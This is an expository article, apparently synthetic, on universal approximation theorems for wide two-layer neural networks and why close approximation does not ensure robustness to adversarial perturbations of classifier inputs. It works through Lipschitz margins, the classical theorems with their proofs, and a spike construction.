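# Universal approximation by wide two-layer networks and whether robust classifiers are reachable at finite width

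## What are a two-layer network and a robust classifier?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one or more numbers. Training changes the adjustable numbers until the outputs fit n examples with known answers. A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and it is robust if small changes to an input do not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Many neural networks classify images accurately but are not robust, because a change too faint for a person to notice can change the answer. Two-layer networks are the simplest networks that can approximate any continuous function, so they are a natural starting point for studying how large a network has to be before it can be robust.

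### The network

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ψ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘψ(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c.

Each of the m terms before the constant is a hidden unit. Unit k multiplies each coordinate of the input x by its own weight and sums the products to get the dot product wₖ·x. It then adds a bias bₖ and applies the activation ψ, a fixed nonlinear function that all the units share. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight aₖ and adds these products to c. The units form the hidden layer, and m is its width. The designer chooses m and ψ before training, which sets the weights, the biases and c. Each unit has d + 2 adjustable numbers and c is one more, so a network of width 1,000 for small colour images with d = 3,072 coordinates has 3,074,001 of them.

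The nonlinearity matters because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a network whose activation is the identity computes only a linear function plus a constant, however wide it is. The usual activation today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane wₖ·x + bₖ = 0 (a line when d = 2) and rises at a constant slope on the other. The graph of a ReLU network of width m is therefore a surface of flat pieces with at most m straight folds.

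The two layers in a "two-layer network" are the hidden layer and the output layer. It is also called a "shallow network" or a "one-hidden-layer network". Usage varies, and *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) is about networks with two hidden layers. Some authors, including Shmalo (2026) in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, also add a linear term v·x to the formula, which only enlarges the set of functions.

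A network of width 2 with two input coordinates is small enough to work by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 1.

At the input (4, 0), the first unit gives 4 and the second gives 0, so f = 3. At (0, 4), the first gives 0 and the second gives 4, so f is again 3. At (2, 2), both units give 0, so f = −1. At most one unit is above zero at any input, so f = |x₁ − x₂| − 1.

### From score to class

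The output f(x) is a score. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. With more classes, the network has one output per class, all computed from the same hidden units, and it predicts the class with the largest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. For two classes, it lies where f(x) = 0.

In the small example, the boundary is two parallel lines, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1. The network classifies inputs between the lines as negative and inputs outside them as positive. No linear score can reproduce these decisions, because a linear score that is positive at (4, 0) and (0, 4) is also positive at their midpoint (2, 2), where the network's score is negative.

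### Small changes, and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x that makes the classifier assign x + δ to a wrong class. The size of δ is at most r, which is called the perturbation radius or perturbation budget. Researchers try to choose r small enough that no change within this limit alters the true class. For example, a slightly altered picture of a cat should still be a picture of a cat.

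Whether δ is small depends on the norm, the rule that assigns it a size. Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

A claim about robustness should specify the norm, because the same change to an image can be within budget in one norm and far over it in the other. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Shifting every value in a picture by 8/255 exactly meets the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 size of the change is 8/255 times √3072, or about 1.74, more than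 three times the ℓ2 budget. Shifting a single value by 0.5 exactly meets the ℓ2 budget, but the ℓ∞ size is also 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

Tiny changes also add up across coordinates. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every coordinate of x in the dot product w·x by the same small amount, each in the direction of its weight's sign. This increases the dot product by that amount times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.01, shifts of 8/255 increase it by about 0.96, although each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003 on average.

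Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change, by ℓ2 size, that would flip a network's answer, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. They found such inputs, hard to tell from the originals by eye, for every network and every sample they tried. One of their networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The paper calls it a two-layer network, but it had two hidden layers of 100 units, so it isn't one in the sense above. It made no errors on its training images and erred on 1.64% of test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused essentially no errors, because random changes rarely fall in the harmful directions that exist near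 every image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that Biggio and colleagues had independently reached a similar finding in computer security, where the worry was an attacker who edits an input to get past a filter.

### How much robustness the data allow

Some radii are out of reach for any classifier, whatever its size. Let 2R be the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes; this is the separation of the data. Take two inputs x and x′ of different classes at exactly that distance, and let z be the point halfway between them. Then z lies at distance R from both. A classifier that stays correct for all changes up to size R around x has to give z the class of x, and around x′ it has to give z the class of x′. It can give z only one class. The same contradiction holds for every radius above R, so the perturbation radius has to be smaller than R.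 (Authors who leave the edge of the ball out of the requirement, among them Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, need a separate argument at r = R. It uses the fact that a network's output is continuous.)

The useful quantity is therefore the robustness ratio ρ = r/R, the radius as a share of the largest conceivable one. It runs from 0, where only the examples themselves need to be classified correctly, up to but not including 1. Kim and colleagues show why r and R do not matter separately. If all inputs are multiplied by 10, both r and R grow tenfold, but a network of the same width can make the same decisions as before if its first-layer weights are divided by 10. Any width that suffices for one dataset at ratio ρ therefore also suffices for the scaled dataset.

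In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ separation between classes in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so R = 0.106, and the usual radius of 0.031 gives ρ ≈ 0.29. For MNIST, a separation of 0.737 and a radius of 0.1 give ρ ≈ 0.27. The highest ρ was about 0.66, for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after three duplicate or very noisy examples were removed. These distances are within finite collections, and images outside them could lie closer together. Still, on this evidence, the usual radii are smaller than R, and overlapping classes do not explain why trained classifiers fail.

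The width-2 network can be less robust than the data allow. Suppose the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are in the positive class and (2, 2) is in the negative. In ℓ2 the separation is √8, so R = √2 ≈ 1.41. The boundary passes at distance 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 from (2, 2) and 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 from the other two points, so the network tolerates changes of up to about 0.71 at all three, which is half of R. Changing the constant from −1 to −2 keeps the width at 2 but moves the boundary halfway between the classes, at distance √2 from every point, which brings ρ as close to 1 as desired.

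### Slope and margin

Distances to the boundary are easy to compute in two dimensions and usually hard in 3,072. Two other quantities give a safe estimate. The Lipschitz constant L of a score function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

with L the smallest number that makes this true. It is the steepest slope anywhere on the surface, and it depends on the norm. The score margin γ is how far the score at a correctly classified input lies from the value where the class changes. With two classes, γ = |f(x)|.

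A perturbation δ changes the score by at most L‖δ‖ and must change it by γ to reach the boundary, so any perturbation smaller than γ/L leaves the class unchanged. For several classes, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) defines the margin as the score of the true class minus the highest other score. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores in the ℓ2 norm, the safe radius is γ/(√2·L), because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the vector does.

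The margin and L don't mean much on their own, because multiplying all the output weights and the constant c by ten makes both ten times larger without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

In the original width-2 example, L = √2 in ℓ2 and the margin at (4, 0) is 3, which gives a safe radius of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, exactly the true distance to the boundary. Raising the second unit's output weight from 1 to 3 doesn't change the function near (4, 0), where that unit outputs zero, and the true distance is still 2.12. But the function becomes three times as steep where that unit is active, so L triples and the guaranteed radius drops to 0.71. A small γ/L therefore does not prove that a classifier is fragile. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within distance r of the input, which recovers the full 2.12 in this example.

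All of this applies to a classifier's score but not to its final answer. The final answer jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it is the same for every input. When Brau and colleagues call a classifier Lipschitz, they therefore mean that its score function is Lipschitz. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) instead uses class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

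### Old inputs and new ones

"The classifier is robust at radius r" can mean two things, and they need not go together.

One kind of robustness is robust memorization, which means that a network gives the correct label on the whole ball of radius r around each of its n training examples. This is a property of the network and its finite training set.

The other concerns new inputs. Robust test error is the probability that, for a new input, some change of size at most r makes the classifier wrong. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines it this way. An input that the classifier gets wrong without any change also counts as an error, so at r = 0 robust test error is the ordinary test error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust test error.

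A new photograph usually lies outside all the small balls around the training images, so a network can classify every point in those balls correctly and still misclassify the photograph. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbations an attack can find within the radius. The network came to fit its training images even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. More training can also increase the error on attacked test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), this error on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.2% partway through training to 51.4% by the end, although the robust loss on the training set kept falling.

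Results have improved since. Of the RobustBench models that Bunzel (2026) reviews in *VanillaBench*, the most robust for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ correctly classifies 93.6% of test images when they are unaltered and 75.28% when they are attacked. Its true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%, since a better attack might fool it on more images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered images. After a decade of work, the most robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack, even at a radius less than a third of R.

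The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region, provided the layer is wide enough. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks, unlike linear classifiers, can at least represent functions that resist adversarial perturbation, but noted that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one. The theorem also does not specify how wide the layer must be. A two-layer ReLU network has at most one fold per unit, and with few folds its score may have to change steeply between neighbouring examples of different classes. Shmalo starts from a conjecture of this kind by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, which says that in high dimension far fewer than n units can fit n noisy labels, but fitting them with a gently sloping score takes about one unit per example. It remains to explain why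 trained networks are so fragile, and whether width is the obstacle.

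## What do the universal approximation theorems prove about wide shallow networks?

A universal approximation theorem fixes an activation ψ, a region of inputs and a measure of closeness, but not the width. In the usual version, which concerns uniform approximation, for every continuous function g on the region and every error η > 0, there is a two-layer network f with |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ η at every x in the region. The width of f may depend on both g and η, so a single width need not work for every continuous function.

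The networks are dense in the continuous functions, much as the fractions are dense in the real numbers. Fractions can get arbitrarily close to √2, although none equals it.

### The theorems and their hypotheses

The classical theorems date from 1989 to 1993 and differ mainly in the activations they allow. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed a continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the standard example, but Cybenko's definition does not require the function to increase everywhere.

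In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) worked with squashing functions, which never decrease and have limits 0 and 1, but may jump. An example is the threshold function, which equals 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The paper also covers measurable targets, which include practically every useful function, even those that jump. The approximation guarantee for these targets is weaker. For any probability distribution over inputs and any η > 0, some network differs from the target by more than η with probability less than η.

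*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) dropped the requirement that the activation have two particular limits. Any bounded, nonconstant activation is enough, and Hornik concluded that universality comes from the architecture rather than from a special choice of activation. ReLU is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it directly. However, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is bounded, since it rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so a pair of ReLU units can replace one bounded unit.

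*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) settled an open question by showing that uniform approximation does not require a continuous activation. It also gave a necessary and sufficient condition on the activation.

| Theorem | Activation ψ | Region | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko | continuous, with limits 0 and 1 | unit cube (every coordinate between 0 and 1) | uniform |
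| Hornik and colleagues, continuous targets | non-decreasing, with limits 0 and 1; jumps allowed | any compact (closed and bounded) set | uniform |
| Hornik and colleagues, measurable targets | the same | all inputs, under any probability distribution | large errors are improbable |
| Hornik, first theorem | bounded, not constant | all inputs, under any finite measure | small average error, for example mean-square |
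| Hornik, second theorem | continuous, bounded, not constant | any compact set | uniform |
| Leshno and colleagues | not a polynomial; bounded on bounded intervals; discontinuities (with their limit points) of total length zero | any compact set | uniform |

Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, proves that two-layer networks with a continuous activation ψ can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every compact set exactly when ψ is not a polynomial. It is easy to show that polynomial activations fail. If ψ(t) = t², then every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of x, and so does the whole network, regardless of its width. The same argument works for any other degree. Proving that every continuous non-polynomial activation suffices takes more work. Pinkus notes that the result was essentially already in a 1944 paper by the mathematician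 Laurent Schwartz.

Cybenko also applied his theorem to classification, dividing the unit cube into finitely many regions, one per class, and taking the class number as the target. This target jumps at the borders between regions, so no continuous network can be close to it everywhere. Cybenko proved that, for any ε > 0, some network is within ε of the target except on a set of volume less than ε. The set of possible errors can therefore be arbitrarily small, but he pointed out that the result does not guarantee where in the cube that set lies.

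### One variable: a staircase

With one input and threshold units, the proof is short enough to give in full. The version here follows lecture notes by Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*. Let g be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is M-Lipschitz, which means that its Lipschitz constant is at most M. Place thresholds at

0, η/M, 2η/M, 3η/M, …

and stop before 1. This takes M/η units, rounded up. Give the first unit the output weight g(0), and give each later unit the amount by which g has changed since the previous threshold. At an input x, all the units whose thresholds lie at or below x output 1 and the rest output 0. The output weights of the active units add up to the value of g at the last threshold before x, because the intermediate values cancel. That threshold is at most η/M away from x, so g has changed by at most M · η/M = η since then. The network is within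 η of g everywhere on the interval.

For M = 10 and η = 0.1, this gives 100 units with thresholds at 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 0.99. At x = 0.537, the 54 units with thresholds up to 0.53 are active and the output is g(0.53), which differs from the true value g(0.537) by at most 10 × 0.007 = 0.07.

The count is close to the best possible for threshold units. Setting each step to the value of g at its middle, instead of its left end, allows steps twice as wide and halves the number to 50. For the target g(x) = 10x, no staircase with fewer than 50 steps can work, because g climbs from 0 to 10 and a flat step stays within 0.1 of g only while g climbs by 0.2 or less. The number of units needed also depends on the activation, since a single ReLU unit reproduces this target exactly.

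ReLU units can also approximate every other M-Lipschitz target g by joining points on the graph of g with straight lines. If M = 10 and the points are 0.02 apart, the error is again at most 0.1, and the network needs 50 units and the constant c.

A continuous function need not be M-Lipschitz for any M, but on a closed, bounded interval there is always some step length over which it changes by at most η. The same staircase works with steps of that length, but M/η no longer gives the number of steps, which can be arbitrarily large.

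### From one variable to many

A hidden unit with d inputs computes ψ(w·x + b), so its output changes only as x moves in the direction of w. Any function of the form h(a·x), where h takes a single number, behaves this way and is called a ridge function. Leshno et al. and Pinkus both use ridge functions to reduce the approximation problem from d dimensions to one.

Start with a continuous function g on a compact region. Some finite sum of ridge functions,

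h₁(a₁·x) + h₂(a₂·x) + … + hₖ(aₖ·x),

is within η/2 of g throughout the region. Exponentials give a quick reason. The product of e^(a·x) and e^(b·x) is e^((a+b)·x), so multiplying two sums of exponentials gives another sum of exponentials. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result in analysis, applies to any family of continuous functions that is closed under addition, scaling and multiplication. If the family can tell any two points apart and its members are not all zero at any point, it comes uniformly close to every continuous function on the region. Hornik and colleagues use cosines in the same way, since cos u · cos v = ½[cos(u + v) + cos(u − v)] also turns products into sums.

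On a bounded region, each aᵢ·x stays within a bounded interval, so a separate one-variable network can approximate each hᵢ on that interval to within η/(2k). Replacing the network's input t by aᵢ·x turns each unit ψ(vt + b) into ψ(v aᵢ·x + b), which is an ordinary hidden unit with weight vector v aᵢ. Adding the k networks gives one two-layer network whose width is the sum of the k widths. Its error is at most η, since the first stage contributes at most η/2 and the second at most k · η/(2k) = η/2.

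The product x₁x₂ on the unit square shows the count at work. It splits exactly into two ridge functions:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The first depends on x₁ + x₂, which runs from 0 to 2, and its slope in that variable is at most 1. The second depends on x₁ − x₂, which runs from −1 to 1, and its slope is at most ½. To keep the total error within 0.1, it is enough to keep each staircase within 0.05, which takes 40 steps for the first and 20 for the second. A threshold network of width 60 therefore computes the product to within 0.1 everywhere on the square.

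The number of directions k can become very large in high dimension. Pinkus shows that a fixed set of d(d + 1)/2 suitably chosen directions is enough to represent all polynomials of degree at most 2 in d variables. For small colour images, with d = 3,072, that is about 4.7 million directions.

Leshno and colleagues likewise suspected that finding the ridge functions is the harder stage, and they gave a reason to discount the other stage. With a specially constructed continuous activation, a single hidden unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable on any bounded interval as closely as desired. Somewhere along its graph, the activation must contain an arbitrarily close copy of every such function. It is impractical for training, but it shows that a bound on width means little unless the activation is specified.

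### Why any activation except a polynomial works

Staircases need an activation that can imitate a step. The full criterion covers activations that look nothing like one, and its proof builds polynomials instead. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, gives a compact version of Pinkus's argument. Suppose first that ψ has derivatives of every order. If it is not a polynomial, there is a bias b at which none of those derivatives is zero. The expression

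[ψ(ht + b) − ψ(b)] / h

is a small network with input t, and as h shrinks it approaches t times the first derivative of ψ at b. Dividing by that derivative, which is a fixed nonzero number, leaves t itself. Differences of differences give t², t³ and all higher powers in the same way. Networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to any polynomial in t, and by Weierstrass's classical theorem polynomials come uniformly close to any continuous function on a bounded interval. Ridge functions then extend the result to d dimensions.

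A polynomial of degree k needs only k + 1 units in this construction, whatever the accuracy. The weights bear the cost instead. Take ψ(t) = e^t and approximate t² on the interval from −1 to 1 by

f(t) = (e^(ht) + e^(−ht) − 2) / h²,

which has two hidden units and a constant. With h = 0.1 the largest error is about 0.0008 and the output weights are 100. With h = 0.01 the error falls to about 0.000008 and the output weights rise to 10,000. The network gets closer by subtracting ever larger numbers that almost cancel.

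If ψ has corners or jumps, as ReLU and the threshold function do, the proof first smooths it. A weighted average of many slightly shifted copies of ψ is close to a smooth function, and such an average is itself a network. At least one of the smooth functions obtained this way is not a polynomial, unless ψ is itself a polynomial (apart from its values on a set of length zero), and the argument above applies to that function.

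The shifts come from the biases, and the theorem can fail without them. Leshno and colleagues give the example ψ(t) = sin t. Without biases, every unit is an odd function, meaning its value at −x is minus its value at x, and so is every sum of units. No such sum can closely approximate cos x, which has the same value at x and −x. Even with the output constant c added, the error is at least about 0.23 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. With biases, a single unit can represent cos x exactly, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

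### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko assumed that some continuous function on the unit cube stays a fixed distance away from every network and derived a contradiction, so his proof does not construct an approximating network.

If there is such a function, the networks fill only part of the space of continuous functions. The Hahn–Banach theorem then supplies a linear measurement, a rule that assigns a number to each continuous function, which gives zero for every network but not for every function. By the Riesz representation theorem, this measurement is a weighted total of the function's values over the cube, where the weights may be positive or negative. In symbols, there is a signed measure μ, not identically zero, for which

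∫ ψ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and b.

Cybenko had to show that only μ = 0 can satisfy this. He multiplied w and b by a factor λ and let λ grow. The unit's output then tends to 1 on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and to 0 on the other, so, with some care over points on the hyperplane itself, every half-space must have total weight zero. Subtracting one half-space from another gives zero for every slab between parallel hyperplanes, and adding up thin slabs gives a zero integral for every bounded function of w·x. These functions include the sines and cosines whose integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and a measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero. This contradicts the assumption, so the networks can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. Hornik's later proof follows the same plan but uses a different argument that μ must be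 zero, which works for any bounded activation that is not constant.

The proof is short and general, but it never constructs a network. The weights matter only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. The error η isn't used after the opening assumption, so we can't use the proof to determine whether approximating a given function to within 0.1 takes ten units or ten billion.

### Inputs outside the region

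The uniform theorems apply only within a bounded region. The staircase with 100 steps for g(x) = 10x is within 0.1 of its target up to x = 1, but beyond that point it stays at 9.9, even at x = 11, where the target is 110. This restriction matters little for images, since pixel values have a fixed range and allowing perturbations of size r only makes the cube slightly larger. It matters more for inputs with no natural limits.

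*Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2024) proves that two-layer networks can approximate, uniformly over all inputs, every continuous function that vanishes at infinity, meaning that its values tend to 0 as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The activation must be continuous and nonlinear and approach a straight line at each end, as ReLU and the usual sigmoids do.

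The result is surprising because, with two or more inputs, no two-layer network vanishes at infinity unless it is zero everywhere. Each unit is constant along hyperplanes, so its output does not decay along them. In two dimensions, van Nuland gets around this by taking a ridge function that is zero outside a narrow strip, rotating it to N evenly spaced angles, and adding the N copies with weights proportional to 1/N. All the strips cross near the origin, where their contributions add up. Far from the origin, at most two strips overlap at any point, and the remaining height is proportional to 1/N, so increasing N makes it as small as desired, though never zero.

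Two-layer networks still cannot approximate many familiar functions on the whole space, including sin x and e^x, unless the activation is chosen to suit them. Another example is a smoothed version of the logical AND. This is a continuous function of two inputs that is 1 when both are at least 1 and 0 when either is at most 0. Every two-layer sigmoidal network, however wide, is off by at least 1/4 somewhere in the plane. If we add a network's outputs at two points equally far out in opposite directions, the sum approaches the same value for almost every direction, because each sigmoidal unit approaches its upper limit at one point and its lower limit at the other. For the AND function, the sum is 1 along directions where both inputs have the same sign and 0 where the signs differ, so no single constant can be close to both. Networks with a second hidden layer can approximate this function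 on the whole plane, and one hidden layer is enough on any bounded square.

### Width, weights, training and slopes

Even inside a bounded region, the theorems do not give the width a network needs. No fixed number of threshold units is enough for all continuous functions, because if a function swings between −1 and 1 more often than the network has steps, the network must miss it by at least 1 somewhere. Pinkus compares this to polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on an interval if the degree is free, but very few if it is fixed. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", and Sutherland notes that for arbitrary continuous functions the number does grow exponentially with dimension. Matching finitely many values takes far fewer units. Hornik and colleagues prove that a network with n squashing units can take any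 prescribed values at n distinct inputs, though this does not constrain the network's output between those inputs.

The theorems also don't bound the weights. Pinkus proves that the hidden weights can all be tiny, below 0.001 for example, but the output weights may then have to be enormous, as in the approximation of t² above. He advises against using such a restricted set of hidden weights in practice.

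Finding suitable weights is a separate problem. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. The theorem does not establish which of these is the cause. According to results Sutherland cites, fitting even a single ReLU unit with the least squared error is NP-hard, so no known efficient method succeeds on every dataset. Neural networks also share their universality with decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and, as Sutherland points out, can approximate any continuous function.

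The theorems do not control a network's slopes, which is their most important omission for robustness. In the g(x) = 10x example, we can replace the 100 threshold units with logistic units steep enough that each completes nearly all of its rise within 0.001 of its threshold, which requires hidden weights of about 6,900. The error is still about 0.1, but near each threshold the network's slope is about 170, seventeen times that of g. The ReLU network that joins points with straight lines meets the same error bound with a slope of at most 10. At the same score margin γ, the logistic network's safe radius γ/L is therefore about seventeen times smaller than the ReLU network's. Hornik proved that networks with a smooth bounded activation can match a smooth function's slopes as well as its values, but a network can be uniformly close to a function without matching its slopes.

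## Why can a close approximation still misclassify a slightly changed input?

Universal approximation theorems are about how close a network's values are to a target function's, while robustness depends on the sign of the network's score being right at every point of a ball around the input. A network can be close to a good target on average and still have the wrong sign somewhere in every such ball. This can't happen if the error is smaller than the target's margin at every point. A network can also be far from the target and still classify every point correctly, since only the sign of the score matters.

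### When closeness is enough

Let g be a target score with the correct sign at an input x, with margin γ = |g(x)| and Lipschitz constant L. Suppose that the network f is within η of g at every point near x. Then f gives the correct class at x + δ for every change δ with

‖δ‖ < (γ − η)/L.

The proof takes two steps. Suppose g(x) = γ is positive. Moving from x to x + δ lowers g by at most L‖δ‖, and replacing g by f lowers the value by at most η more, so

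f(x + δ) ≥ g(x + δ) − η ≥ γ − L‖δ‖ − η.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < (γ − η)/L. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative g(x).

With γ = 1, L = 5 and η = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.75/5 = 0.15. The target is safe up to 0.2, so the approximation error reduces the radius by 0.05. The bound is the best possible from these three numbers, because if g falls from x at slope 5 and f is g − 0.25 everywhere, f reaches zero at a distance of exactly 0.15. If η is as large as γ, there is no guarantee, because f may already have the wrong sign at x.

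The bound depends on L, the slope of the target, and not on the slope of the network. For example, the logistic staircase for g(x) = 10x has a slope of about 170. Subtracting 5 from both functions gives a classifier with its boundary at x = 0.5. At x = 0.7, the target's margin is 2 and the error is about 0.1, so the network's decision is safe for changes up to about 1.9/10 = 0.19, close to the true distance of 0.2 to the boundary. The network's own ratio γ/L guarantees only about 0.012 because the steps are steep, but they are too low to change the sign.

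With several classes, an error of η in each score can shift the difference between two scores by 2η. The guaranteed radius is therefore the margin minus 2η, divided by √2·L in the ℓ2 norm, as before, or by 2L in ℓ∞, as Brau and colleagues show. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) gives the example of a classifier with L = 1 and scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Each score can move by at most the size of the input change, so the order of the scores cannot reverse until that size reaches 0.5. If a network approximates these scores only to within 0.1, the guaranteed radius drops to (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

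All of this assumes that the target classifies x correctly. Where the target is confidently wrong, a close approximation is also wrong throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues make the same point about robustness certificates, which show that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

### Narrow spikes

Many approximation theorems and most training methods control an average error instead of the largest one. The bound above then fails, and it can fail badly even for a network with one input.

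Let the target be g(x) = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, so that every input belongs to the positive class. Place 100 data points at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. Starting at each data point p, subtract from the target a triangular spike of height 2 whose base is b = one millionth wide. Three ReLU units produce one spike:

4,000,000 × [ReLU(x − p) − 2 ReLU(x − p − b/2) + ReLU(x − p − b)].

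A two-layer network of width 300 with output constant 1 therefore computes the whole function. The squared error of one spike, summed over the interval, is 2² × b/3, or about 0.0000013. For 100 spikes it is about 0.00013, and its square root, the root-mean-square error, is about 0.012.

This classifier's score is exactly 1 at every data point, and its ordinary test error on uniformly distributed inputs is only 0.005%. But the score falls to zero a quarter of a millionth to the right of each data point, and just beyond that the class is wrong. Every point in the interval is within 0.0051 of a misclassified input, so the robust test error at r = 0.0051 is 100%.

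A random shift of up to 0.0051 from a data point produces a misclassified input only about once in 20,000 tries. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast between random and deliberately chosen changes in trained networks. The construction is no harder in higher dimensions, since the same 300 units can use only the first coordinate. Each spike then becomes a thin slab across the whole cube.

Requiring a smaller average error does not prevent these misclassifications. Narrowing the spikes makes the root-mean-square error arbitrarily small, but moves the misclassified inputs even closer to the data points. The uniform error stays at 2, so the bound above does not apply. Cybenko's classification theorem does not rule out the same failure, because it limits the volume of the misclassified set but not its location.

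The example shows only what average closeness permits, since nobody would train a network with output weights of four million. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves a less contrived result. For large families of well-behaved data distributions, there are networks with no training or validation errors whose classifications can be changed by almost any small perturbation on nearly half of the data. Stable networks with the same architecture also minimise the loss on the same data. The paper also finds infinitely many pairs of accurate networks, one stable and one unstable, whose weights are as close together as desired. The spikes show how this can happen. When their height is 0.999, the score never falls below 0.001 and every decision is right, but raising the height to 1.001 creates a misclassified input beside every data point.

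### Closeness under many input distributions

A network's average error depends on how likely each input is, and an attacker changes those probabilities. One remedy is to require a small average error under every distribution in a set. Ceylan and Prömel (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Approximation Property of Neural Networks*, prove that this is possible when the set is weakly compact. Roughly, this means that all the distributions have densities relative to one common distribution, and none of them can put much probability on a very small set. For every bounded target function, including discontinuous ones, and every ε > 0, there is a single network whose average absolute error is below ε under all the distributions in the set.

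The proof first approximates the target under the common distribution, in a norm that penalises large errors more heavily than the mean does. Under any other distribution in the set, the average error is at most twice the product of this norm of the error and a matching norm of that distribution's density. Weak compactness keeps the density norms below a fixed bound, so a single approximation with a small enough error in the first norm has a small average error under every distribution in the set.

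A simple example is the set of all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with density at most 10. The spike network passes this test too, because its average absolute error is 0.0001 under the uniform distribution and therefore at most 0.001 under any distribution in the set. An attacker who moves every input onto the nearest spike produces a distribution outside the set, since it is concentrated on 0.005% of the interval and has an average density there of 20,000. The paper also covers sets that cap relative entropy, a measure of how far a distribution departs from a nominal one. For any cap, sufficiently narrow spikes pass that test as well.

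To rule out spikes, the set would have to include distributions that put all their probability on a single input. The average error under such a distribution is the error at that input, so the requirement is again uniform approximation. Distributional robustness in this sense protects against a shift in the population of inputs, but not against an adversary who chooses a separate change for each input.

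### Right decisions from a poor approximation

The bound gives a sufficient condition for robustness, but a network can violate it badly and still be robust. For example, suppose a network equals its target exactly, with scores between −1 and 1. Multiplying its output weights and constant by 1,000 changes no decision but raises the uniform error from 0 to as much as 999.

The numbers used to label the classes are just as arbitrary. *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) compares two functions on the intervals from −1 to −ε and from ε to 1. One labels the intervals 0 and 1, and the other labels them 0 and 1,000. Both describe the same classification problem, but their Lipschitz constants are 1/(2ε) and 1000/(2ε). Both constants grow without limit as ε approaches 0. Liu and Hansen expect such growth in practice, because collecting more data tends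 to reveal closer pairs of inputs from different classes.

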